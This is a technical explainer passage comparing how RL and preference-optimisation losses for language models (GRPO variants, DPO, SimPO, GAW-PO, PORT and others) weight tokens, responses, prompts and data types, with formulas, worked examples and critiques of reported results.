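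The example batch has two prompts. The first has two good responses of 100 tokens each and two bad ones of 300 tokens each, and the second has four responses of 1,000 tokens each. In the table, $P$ is the number of prompts, $N_p$ is the number of tokens in prompt $p$'s group, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $L$ is the constant divisor. The weight is the non-negative factor that multiplies the signed term.

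| Rule | Weight of one token | Good responses' share of the first prompt | First prompt's share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean (GRPO) | $1/(PG\,T_i)$ | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt mean (DAPO) | $1/(P\,N_p)$ | 25% | 50% |
| Token mean over the batch | $1/N$ | 25% | 17% |
| Token sum with a constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | $1/(PG\,L)$ | 25% | 17% |

The sequence mean also gives each prompt the same total if all groups have the same number of responses. The bottom two rules produce the same shares, but the token mean's divisor changes from batch to batch. The value of the constant matters little in practice. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which fits ten recent GRPO-style methods into one formula, finds that multiplying all rewards by the same number largely doesn't affect training with the common optimiser AdamW.

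### Why papers disagree about long responses

Liu, Chen and colleagues report that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues report that it gives long responses too little weight. Both statements are correct, although they sound contradictory.

Under the sequence mean, each of the four responses to the first prompt gets 25% of that prompt's weight, so each token gets 0.25% in a short response and 0.083% in a long one. Under the token mean, every token gets 0.125%, which adds up to 12.5% for a short response and 37.5% for a long one. When responses differ in length, weighting them equally means weighting their tokens unequally, and vice versa, so a claim that a rule favours long responses is incomplete without specifying whether the weight is per response or per token.

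The effect on the model's behaviour also depends on the sign of the advantage. Among correct responses, the sequence mean reinforces each token of a short response more strongly, so training favours short responses. Among incorrect responses, it penalises each token of a long response less, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that a model that is usually right should drift towards shorter responses, and one that is usually wrong towards longer ones.

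Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both algorithms. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this growth. On five test sets, its accuracy was similar and its incorrect responses were substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO drops two divisions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length, although the argument about signs makes that division the likely cause. Many researchers had read the longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length, but some of the growth may have come from the division by length.

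Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining out of habit. It is harmless there because every sequence has the same length.

Liu, Yin and colleagues also removed a division by length, and responses became longer. They started from GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio per response and clips whole responses. GSPO's gradient still contains the factor $1/T_i$. They argue that the resulting length bias is mild in GRPO because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance in each step. GSPO clips far more tokens, and with the usual settings it discards more incorrect responses than correct ones. The remaining gradient comes mostly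 from correct responses, for which the bias favours brevity. When they trained a vision-language model under otherwise identical conditions, responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the $1/T_i$. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, LUSPO scored up to 2.9% higher than GSPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to 6.9% higher with a 30-billion-parameter one. Response length also depended on the training data. GSPO's responses shrank when the vision-language model trained on one dataset, but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. Length is therefore not a simple test of the loss reduction, since longer responses may also earn more reward.

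The two teams also disagree about whether length is desirable. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat longer responses as room for more complex reasoning, while Liu, Chen and colleagues treat much of the growth in length as waste. Although LUSPO is called length-unbiased, it gives a 300-token response three times the total weight of a 100-token one. Huang and colleagues regard that imbalance as a bias when length differs between correct and incorrect responses.

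### Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues derive this bias for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each incorrect one has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Multiplying each by the number of responses gives $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ on both sides, so the two sides balance if every response counts equally. Pooling tokens multiplies each side by its average length as well:

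$$J_{\text{token}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_{+}\,\bar\delta_{+} - \bar T_{-}\,\bar\delta_{-}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the group's total number of tokens, $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the token averages of $\phi_{i,t}/\hat A_i$ on each side. In the example, the incorrect side has three times the weight of the correct side. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling.

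This is another case of informative cluster size, with responses as the clusters and tokens as their members. The mean advantage in the example is 0 over responses but −0.5 over tokens, and the covariance formula from the previous section gives this difference.

Their solution, Balanced Aggregation, takes a token mean over the correct responses and another over the incorrect ones, then combines them in proportion to the number of responses:

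$$J_{\text{BA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{correct}}\phi_{i,t} + \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{incorrect}}\phi_{i,t}\right]$$

A survey statistician would call Balanced Aggregation a stratified average. In the example, it gives the good responses 50% of the weight, as the sequence mean does. If the two good responses had 50 and 150 tokens instead of 100 each, the sequence mean would still give each of them 25%, while Balanced Aggregation would give the shorter one 12.5% and the longer one 37.5%.

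The team compared the three rules on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The team tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with eight attempts at each problem. The table gives the average accuracy across the six benchmarks, in percent, at the best point of training and at the end.

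| Model and training data | Sequence mean, peak / end | Token mean, peak / end | Balanced Aggregation, peak / end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

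Huang and colleagues say that Balanced Aggregation consistently improves stability and final performance, but their results are more mixed. Across 16 comparisons, covering both accuracy and how often at least one of the eight attempts succeeded, Balanced Aggregation was best in 10 and the other two rules were best in 3 each. At peak accuracy, the best and worst rules differed by at most 1.4 points. The gaps were larger at the end of training, up to 3.4 points, mainly because the token mean lost about five points from its peak on Qwen3-1.7B. The paper gives no error margins for its averages.

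The team attributes the differences to response length. The token mean should do better when lengths vary widely, and the sequence mean when incorrect responses are much longer than correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more variation in length and Qwen3-1.7B generally had the larger length gap, which fits the theory. But with only two models, many other differences between them could explain the results equally well. The ranking is also less clear than the theory suggests, since the sequence mean finished ahead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO-17k, and the token mean had the higher peak on Qwen3-1.7B with Polaris.

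They offer the training loss as further evidence. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it stayed far above zero under the token mean and close to zero under the other two rules. This confirms that incorrect responses were longer. But a loss above zero does not show that the model is learning badly, because when the ratios are near 1, the loss is minus the weighted average advantage. In the example, that loss is +0.5.

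### Ceilings and speed in longer runs

A rule that leads after 500 steps may not lead after 5,000. Khatri and colleagues addressed this by fitting a curve to each training run. If $R_C$ is the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount of computing $C$, their curve is

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

The curve starts at $R_0$ and levels off at a ceiling $R_{\max}$. The exponent $s$ and the midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$, where the run has made half its total gain, describe how quickly it rises. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU hours.

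They first compared the sequence mean, the prompt mean and the batch-wide token mean by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. The fitted curves in their appendix gave the prompt mean the highest performance ceiling, so they included it in their final recipe, ScaleRL. They then tested each ingredient of the recipe by switching it back to the original choice and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. With the sequence mean restored, the ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the other variants' ceilings, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. The variants differed mainly in how fast they improved, so the researchers concluded that loss aggregation mostly affects how efficiently a model learns and hardly affects its final performance.

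The long runs are better evidence than the short ones, because the original setup became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The long runs did not include the batch-wide token mean, so the evidence about that rule comes only from the short comparison. For comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early tests. The error margin also matters for interpreting Balanced Aggregation's results. The two studies use different measures, but repeating the same run can produce a gap of about one or two points between single runs.

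### Weighting prompts by difficulty

The standard deviation in GRPO's advantage acts as a weight on prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its effect when rewards are 0 or 1. Let $q$ be the share of a prompt's responses that are correct, $\bar s_+$ the average gradient of the log-probability over those responses, and $\bar s_-$ the average over the incorrect ones. Leaving length aside, GRPO's update for the prompt is

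$$g = q\,\frac{1-q}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+ \;-\; (1-q)\,\frac{q}{\sigma}\,\bar s_- = \sigma d, \qquad d = \bar s_+ - \bar s_-$$

because the standard deviation $\sigma$ equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Without the division, the same steps give $\sigma^2 d$. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, the size of the step in a large group is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and to $p(1-p)$ without it, if the contrast between correct and incorrect responses is equally strong.

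Prompts that the model solves half the time produce the largest step under both rules, but with the division, the step shrinks more slowly as the success rate moves away from 50%. A prompt with a 5% success rate gets 44% of the largest step with the division and 19% without it. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because GRPO gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than the gradient of the average success rate would.

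Bay and Yearick also state that, with large groups, leaving out the division maximises the average of $p$ over prompts, whereas dividing maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Without the division, raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. With it, the first improvement counts almost twice as much as the second. Someone who cares most about the hardest problems might therefore prefer to keep the division, even though it has been called a bias.

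Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. These figures assume very large groups of responses per prompt. A simulation with eight responses per prompt, using starting success rates drawn from the same data, gave 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

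Small groups dampen the effect because many of them supply no signal at all. If all responses are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero. This happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

which is 66% for a prompt with a 5% success rate and eight responses. Over the whole of Big-Math it is 44%. DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Larger groups would also help, but 11.2% of the problems had success rates of exactly 0 or 1 in the recorded attempts. If those are the true rates, these problems can never contribute, whatever their weight.

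In the simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each problem had its own single parameter, so progress on hard problems could not harm performance on easy ones, whereas in a language model it might. Khatri and colleagues tried dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing at all, and the three versions performed about equally well. They measured the average pass rate, which could hide a shift in progress from some prompts to others.

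Leaving prompts out made more difference in their early tests. The ceiling rose when they excluded groups whose responses all received the same reward from the average. These groups add nothing to the gradient but still count in the divisor, so including them shrinks every step by an amount that varies from batch to batch. The ceiling also rose when they permanently removed prompts that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

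### An unbiased gradient or equal responses

The conflict between the sequence mean and the token sum goes deeper than speed. If the estimand is the gradient of the model's expected reward, only one way of weighting tokens by response length is unbiased in general. For any quantity $f(y)$ that depends on the response, the gradient of its expected value is the expected value of $f(y)$ times the gradient of the response's log-probability. If $f$ is a constant, its expected value cannot change, so the gradient is zero. Subtracting a fixed baseline $b$ from the reward therefore changes nothing on average. And since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities,

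$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t)\right]$$

Each token has the factor $r-b$, whatever the response's length. This is Dr. GRPO's rule, apart from constants and clipping. Using the group's mean reward as the baseline only scales the result by $(G-1)/G$, because the mean includes the response's own reward.

Dividing by length gives something else. As Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows, for a fixed baseline

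$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-b}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{T}\right] - b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

The first term on the right raises reward per token, so a correct answer of 100 tokens is worth three times as much as one of 300 tokens. The second term discourages short responses in general, and its strength depends on the baseline, which no longer cancels.

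Suppose that all four responses in the group of four begin with the same ten tokens, perhaps a restatement of the question. Those tokens can't be why some responses were correct and others wrong. With a constant divisor and advantages of +1 and −1, the two pushes up and the two pushes down on each shared token cancel. Under the sequence mean they add up to 2/100 − 2/300, or about 0.013, so training makes the shared opening more likely. If the correct responses had been the longer ones, training would have made it less likely. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* finds the same systematic bias on shared opening tokens whenever the weights are uneven.

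An unbiased gradient therefore gives a 300-token response three times the total token weight of a 100-token response. In general, a gradient can be unbiased and give every response the same total weight only if all responses are equally long. Ding and colleagues examined this conflict in July 2026 for broader classes of models, under explicit assumptions about which behaviours a model can represent.

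The conflict is partly about what counts as equal. The token sum multiplies each response's log-probability by its advantage and does not adjust for length. Someone who regards a response as a single choice may say that the token sum already treats long and short responses alike. The sequence mean instead gives every response the same total token weight.

For the same reason, the batch shares in the first table don't show how much each prompt counts in the objective. Under the constant divisor, the prompt with short responses has only 17% of the token weight, but both prompts' expected rewards count equally. The other prompt's extra tokens only add terms to the log-probabilities of its longer responses. Under the sequence mean, a prompt whose answers all have 1,000 tokens counts a tenth as much in the objective as one whose answers all have 100, although the two have equal shares of the token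 weight. The prompt mean has the same effect. The batch-wide token mean divides by the batch's total token count, which is random, so like the Hájek estimator it has a bias that shrinks as the batch grows.

A biased gradient can still improve the model, but it isn't guaranteed to. Schwab gives an example with three possible responses: a failure of 100 tokens with probability 0.1, a correct response of one token with probability 0.1, and a correct response of 100 tokens with probability 0.8. The length-normalised update favours the short correct response so strongly that it pushes the long correct one down, even more than it pushes down the failure. Because the long one makes up most of the model's responses, some of the probability it loses goes to the failure, and the success rate falls.

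This requires an extreme difference in length. Schwab checked 1,176 such models, varying the three probabilities. None moved in the wrong direction when the long responses were up to 10 times as long as the short one, but 13% did when they were 100 times as long. A reversal also requires lengths to differ among the correct responses or among the incorrect ones. A gap between the average lengths of the two kinds is not enough, because any weights that are constant within each kind still give a direction that leads to improvement. Balanced Aggregation comes close to meeting this condition, since it gives all tokens on the same side equal weight within a group. But that weight depends on the lengths in the group, so the proof does not cover this method.

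In Schwab's simulated training runs, the biased, length-normalised rule did worse than the unbiased rule at first but ended with a higher average reward. The policy had nine parameters and began with an average reward of 0.855. After 512 responses, the length-normalised rule had lowered the average reward by 0.004, while the unbiased rule had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 responses, the average reward was 0.971 with the length-normalised rule and 0.955 with the unbiased one. The final ranking was the same at all three learning rates that Schwab tried. An unbiased gradient gives the right direction on average for the next small step, but following it is not necessarily the fastest way to increase reward over thousands of steps.

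### Rewards learned from people

When the reward comes from human preferences, weighting prompts also weights the people who write them. Suppose one user asks for essays and receives 1,000-token answers, while another asks quick questions and receives 100-token answers. Under the sequence mean or the prompt mean, the first user's expected reward counts about a tenth as much per prompt as the second's. Dividing by a constant instead avoids this. The experiments on mathematics and code could not reveal such an effect, because the correctness of an answer in those domains does not depend on who asks.

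Dividing by the standard deviation could also matter more. In a group split evenly between detailed and concise responses, the reward gap of 1.27 gives advantages of ±0.63 before the division. A gap of 0.1, which corresponds to 52% of comparisons favouring detail, gives only ±0.05. After the division, both become +1 and −1, so a near tie among the annotators affects the model as strongly as a clear majority. With more varied responses, the division preserves the relative spacing of the rewards but not their overall scale on each prompt. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, as ScaleRL does, preserves differences in scale between prompts. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) studies GRPO as a way of aggregating preferences, with this shifting and scaling of rewards as one step.

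A learned reward can itself be biased toward shorter or longer responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training with a continuous score instead of a right-or-wrong check, on math problems where the score could still be compared with the truth. Among correct responses, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for those approaching the length limit. Training on this score made responses 35% shorter. With three progressively stronger corrections for length, training instead made them 4% shorter, 13% longer and 34% longer. Neither change meant that shorter or longer responses were more often correct. A reward model trained on the preferences of people who like detail could make responses longer, so a developer who sees responses growing would have to check the reward for a length bias before blaming the loss reduction.

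## Tokens and comparisons in pairwise preference losses

GRPO's averages apply to responses that already have rewards. DPO works directly on comparisons, and its loss has one term per comparison, however long the two responses are. Length still matters because DPO scores each response by summing over its tokens. The number of comparisons per prompt also matters.

### A sum or a mean inside the logistic function

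Let $\delta_t$ be the log of the probability that the model in training gives to token $t$, minus the log of the reference model's probability for it. Apart from the term that cancels within a pair, DPO's implicit reward for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with a mean. Their method also drops the reference model and asks the chosen response to win by a fixed margin $\gamma$:

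$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_c}\log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_r}\log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $T_c$ and $T_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The division by length sits inside the logistic function, so it changes the scores that the loss compares. It also changes how hard each comparison pulls on the model. If $u$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the gradient of the DPO loss is

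$$\nabla \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_c}\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{chosen},t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{rejected},t})\right]$$

With a mean, each of the two sums has its own divisor, $T_c$ or $T_r$, and $\sigma(-u)$ takes a different value because $u$ does.

Suppose Ben prefers a concise answer of 100 tokens to a detailed one of 300. Relative to the reference model, training has so far raised the average log-probability per token by 0.10 for the concise answer and 0.05 for the detailed one. The table works through this pair twice, first summing the log-probabilities over tokens and then averaging them. To isolate the effect of averaging, both versions keep the reference model and leave out $\gamma$. The averaged version sets $\beta$ to 20 to offset dividing by a typical length of 200 tokens. The push is the number that multiplies the gradient of a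 token's log-probability.

| | Sum, β = 0.1 | Mean, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the concise answer (chosen) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Score of the detailed answer (rejected) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap $u$ | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Factor $\sigma(-u)$ | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Push up on each concise token | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Push down on each detailed token | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Total push, concise / detailed | 6.2 / 18.7 | 5.4 / 5.4 |

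The model currently favours the answer Ben rejected under the sum and the one he chose under the mean, so his comparison affects the update more strongly under the sum. If Ana judged the same pair and chose the detailed answer, her factor would be 0.38 under the sum and 0.73 under the mean. Ben's comparison would therefore have 1.6 times the effect of Ana's under the sum, while Ana's would have 2.7 times the effect of Ben's under the mean, although both have the same weight in the loss. These factors change with every update, so no fixed sampling design can reproduce them.

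The bottom row shows the same conflict as in GRPO between weighting tokens equally and weighting responses equally. Meng and colleagues say this conflict is why long responses can dominate DPO training.

Choosing the sum or the mean does not change the share of comparisons that the loss is fitted to. If 78% of the comparisons favour detail, both versions reach their minimum at a gap of 1.27, but that gap affects the model's behaviour differently. Under the sum, it multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by more than 300,000, as the exact solution for $\beta = 0.1$ requires. Under the mean, it only requires the two per-token averages to differ by 0.063. The model can get there by raising the detailed answer's average, which multiplies its odds by about 176 million, or by lowering the concise answer's, which multiplies them by about 560. The loss is just as low if the detailed answer's average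 falls by 0.05 and the concise one's by 0.113, but the detailed answer's odds then shrink to about a fortieth of what they were. The mean therefore breaks DPO's link between how often annotators choose each answer and how often the model gives it.

Meng and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that average log-probability is roughly what guides generation. They found that, after DPO training, average log-probability reversed the order of almost half the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. Their argument suits methods such as beam search, which often rank candidate answers by that average. It is weaker for ordinary sampling, where the chance of producing an answer depends on its total log-probability.

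### When dividing by length helps

The reference model removes much of the effect of length. When DPO training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so every $\delta_t$ is zero and every response scores 0. Without a reference model, each score would start as a sum of raw log-probabilities. At an average of −1 per token, the concise answer would start at −100 and the detailed one at −300, and length would decide almost every comparison.

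Meng and colleagues tested both methods with and without the division on two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter open model. For Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the plain model on open data and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For Mistral-Instruct, they took a model that already followed instructions, had it write five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and kept the best and the worst according to a ranking model. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to its own on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length.

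| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (sum) | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with a per-token mean | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO (mean) | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with a sum | 11.9% | 19.1% |

SimPO depended on the mean in both settings, as expected from the argument about raw log-probabilities. With the mean, DPO's length-corrected win rate rose 5.9 points on Mistral-Base and fell 5.1 points on Mistral-Instruct. According to Meng and colleagues, the chosen responses in the Mistral-Base data strongly tended to be longer than the rejected ones, while the lengths in the Mistral-Instruct data were similar. The uncorrected win rate on Mistral-Base also rose, from 12.5% to 17.7%, so the correction for length does not fully explain the gain. However, these are only two settings, and they differ in more than response length.

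The mean did not reliably make answers shorter either. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's AlpacaEval answers were 26% longer than DPO's. Replacing SimPO's mean with a sum made its answers another quarter longer on Mistral-Base but 6% shorter on Mistral-Instruct.

These results date from 2024, and newer comparisons do not show a general advantage for the mean. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Over three runs, DPO averaged 41.0 and SimPO 40.6. The benchmarks did not measure the quality of chat answers, where SimPO had done well, and the two methods also differ in their use of a reference model and a margin.

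Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, added a per-token mean to DPO together with a penalty. The penalty addresses a known weakness of pairwise losses, which is that the probabilities of both responses can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. Some of the lost probability then goes to answers that nobody judged. The penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}) + \bar\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)^2$$

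where $\bar\pi$ is the response's probability raised to the power $1/T$. It grows whenever the pair's combined length-normalised probability moves away from its starting value. Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the mean and the penalty came as a package, the gains do not show what the mean contributes by itself.

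### Giving tokens unequal weights

Both the sum and the mean give every token in a response equal weight. Im and colleagues found that training changes some tokens much more than others. After DPO training of the Llama model, most tokens had a $\delta_t$ between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10. One such token cancels a gain of 0.1 on each of 100 others. Dividing by length does not prevent this, because it scales every token's $\delta_t$ by the same factor.

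GAW-PO, the method that Dutulescu and colleagues propose, changes the weights on the rejected side. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, yet DPO pushes down all of its tokens. GAW-PO first computes the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely, then measures how well it aligns with the gradient for the chosen response, and with the average gradient for all chosen responses in the dataset. If $s_t$ is the larger of the two alignments, the token's weight is

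$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{k} |s_{k}|}\right)$$

When alignment is strong, suppressing the token would also suppress something useful, so the token gets a low weight. The formula keeps these weights between 0.27 and 0.73, while tokens in the chosen response have a weight of 1.

GAW-PO averaged 42.0 on the 11 benchmarks, one point more than DPO. Part of the effect could come from penalizing rejected responses less, but random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse. The choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice among these methods. DPO did best with $\beta$ at about 0.02 and collapsed at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached 47.8. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though the team could reuse them across runs.

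Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token weights for a different purpose, which is to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. They derive that a token should count for less when its label is more likely to be wrong and its gradient is large. Neither quantity is cheap to obtain, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all tokens in a batch by the probability that the model gives them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares the chosen and rejected tokens at each position. With $F_{c,t}$ and $F_{r,t}$ for their ranks, both tokens at position $t$ get the weight

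$$w_t = 1.5\, e^{-0.3\,(F_{r,t} - F_{c,t})}$$

The weight is low when the model assigns the rejected token a higher probability than the chosen one. In a check on 8,752 tokens, the difference in ranks correlated at 0.45 with the quantity it replaces.

Zhu and colleagues tested PORT by reversing 30% of the labels in the AlpacaFarm dataset. With LLaMA2-7B, PORT reached a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for the best competing method, which filters the data. With Qwen3-4B, PORT reached 53.6% and the filtering method 53.8%. PORT's weights all lie between 1.11 and 2.02. Setting every weight to 1.5 would have exactly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.5, so some of PORT's gain over DPO may come from a larger effective $\beta$.

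In this experiment, a reversed label is wrong by construction. Zhu and colleagues also count disagreement between annotators as a source of noise, but that reasoning is less secure. Once the model favours detailed answers, it assigns a low probability to Ben's choice of a concise one, and PORT will tend to give his comparison less weight than Ana's even though Ben has made no mistake. A method that discounts surprising labels can protect a model from careless annotators, but it can also strengthen whichever preference the model learned first.

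### Several comparisons from one prompt

To keep InstructGPT prompts with nine ranked responses from having six times the weight of those with four, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs that a ranking of $K$ responses yields:

$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The team made two changes at once, but only grouping each prompt's pairs in the same batch plausibly explains the reduction in overfitting. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, each response took part in $K-1$ separate updates, so with nine responses per prompt, the reward model trained on each one eight times in a single pass. The model already tended to overfit after one pass over the data, and shuffling amounted to several passes. With grouping, the model scores each response once and the results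 are combined into one update. Validation accuracy and loss both improved greatly, and the calculation took less compute.

The division, in contrast, determines how much each prompt counts. If every prompt had nine responses, dividing by 36 would only rescale the loss, and shuffled pairs would overfit as before. A developer could shuffle the pairs and give each one a weight of $2/(K(K-1))$. The expected gradient at any moment would be the same as with grouping, but the repeated exposure would remain. InstructGPT's improvement is therefore evidence for grouping the pairs, but it provides little evidence about whether prompts should have equal weight.

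There are reasons to think that six times the weight is too much. Pairs from one ranking are not independent pieces of evidence, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. Eight comparisons between neighbours in a ranking of nine imply the other 28. Lambert describes an alternative, the Plackett-Luce model, which the developers of the Starling models used. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of nine responses, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on:

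$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. If all responses start with equal rewards, the loss on a ranking of $K$ responses is $\log K!$, which is 12.8 for nine responses and 3.2 for four. A ranking of nine then has four times the weight of a ranking of four. It would have six times the weight if we counted pairs, and equal weight if we counted prompts.

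Giving prompts equal weight again creates an inequality elsewhere, because the top response in a longer ranking gets a smaller push. When all rewards are equal, the top response in a ranking of $K$ wins $K-1$ pairs and gets a push of ½ from each. Dividing by the number of pairs, $K(K-1)/2$, makes its total push $1/K$, so the best of nine responses gets 1/9 and the best of four gets 1/4.

The effect of averaging over pairs rather than prompts depends on how the developer chose which prompts got long rankings. If the number of responses is unrelated to the prompt or the annotator, the covariance formula for informative cluster size gives a gap of zero, so the two means estimate the same thing. If longer rankings went to easier prompts or faster annotators, a mean over pairs would give those prompts or people more weight. Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs removes that particular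 imbalance.

A developer can also avoid the issue by keeping one pair per prompt, as Meng and colleagues did for Mistral-Instruct, though this discards the three middle responses. Researchers face the same choice when they turn scores into pairs, as they do with PRISM.

### Weights between kinds of data

Sometimes a developer wants one kind of comparison to count for more. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons at the AI company Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the rejected one. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. By default, each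 comparison had equal weight, so the number of comparisons of each kind determined the balance between the two aims.

To change it, they multiplied the harmlessness loss by a constant:

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda L_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \lambda \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 10\}$$

If each loss is a sum over its comparisons, harmlessness has 31% of the total weight at $\lambda = 1$ and 82% at $\lambda = 10$. Helpfulness and harmlessness would have equal weight at a $\lambda$ of about 2.2. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

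In a related experiment, Bai and colleagues varied the data instead of the weights. They changed the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, keeping the total at 42,000. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. With mixed data, the larger models were again less sensitive to the exact proportions.

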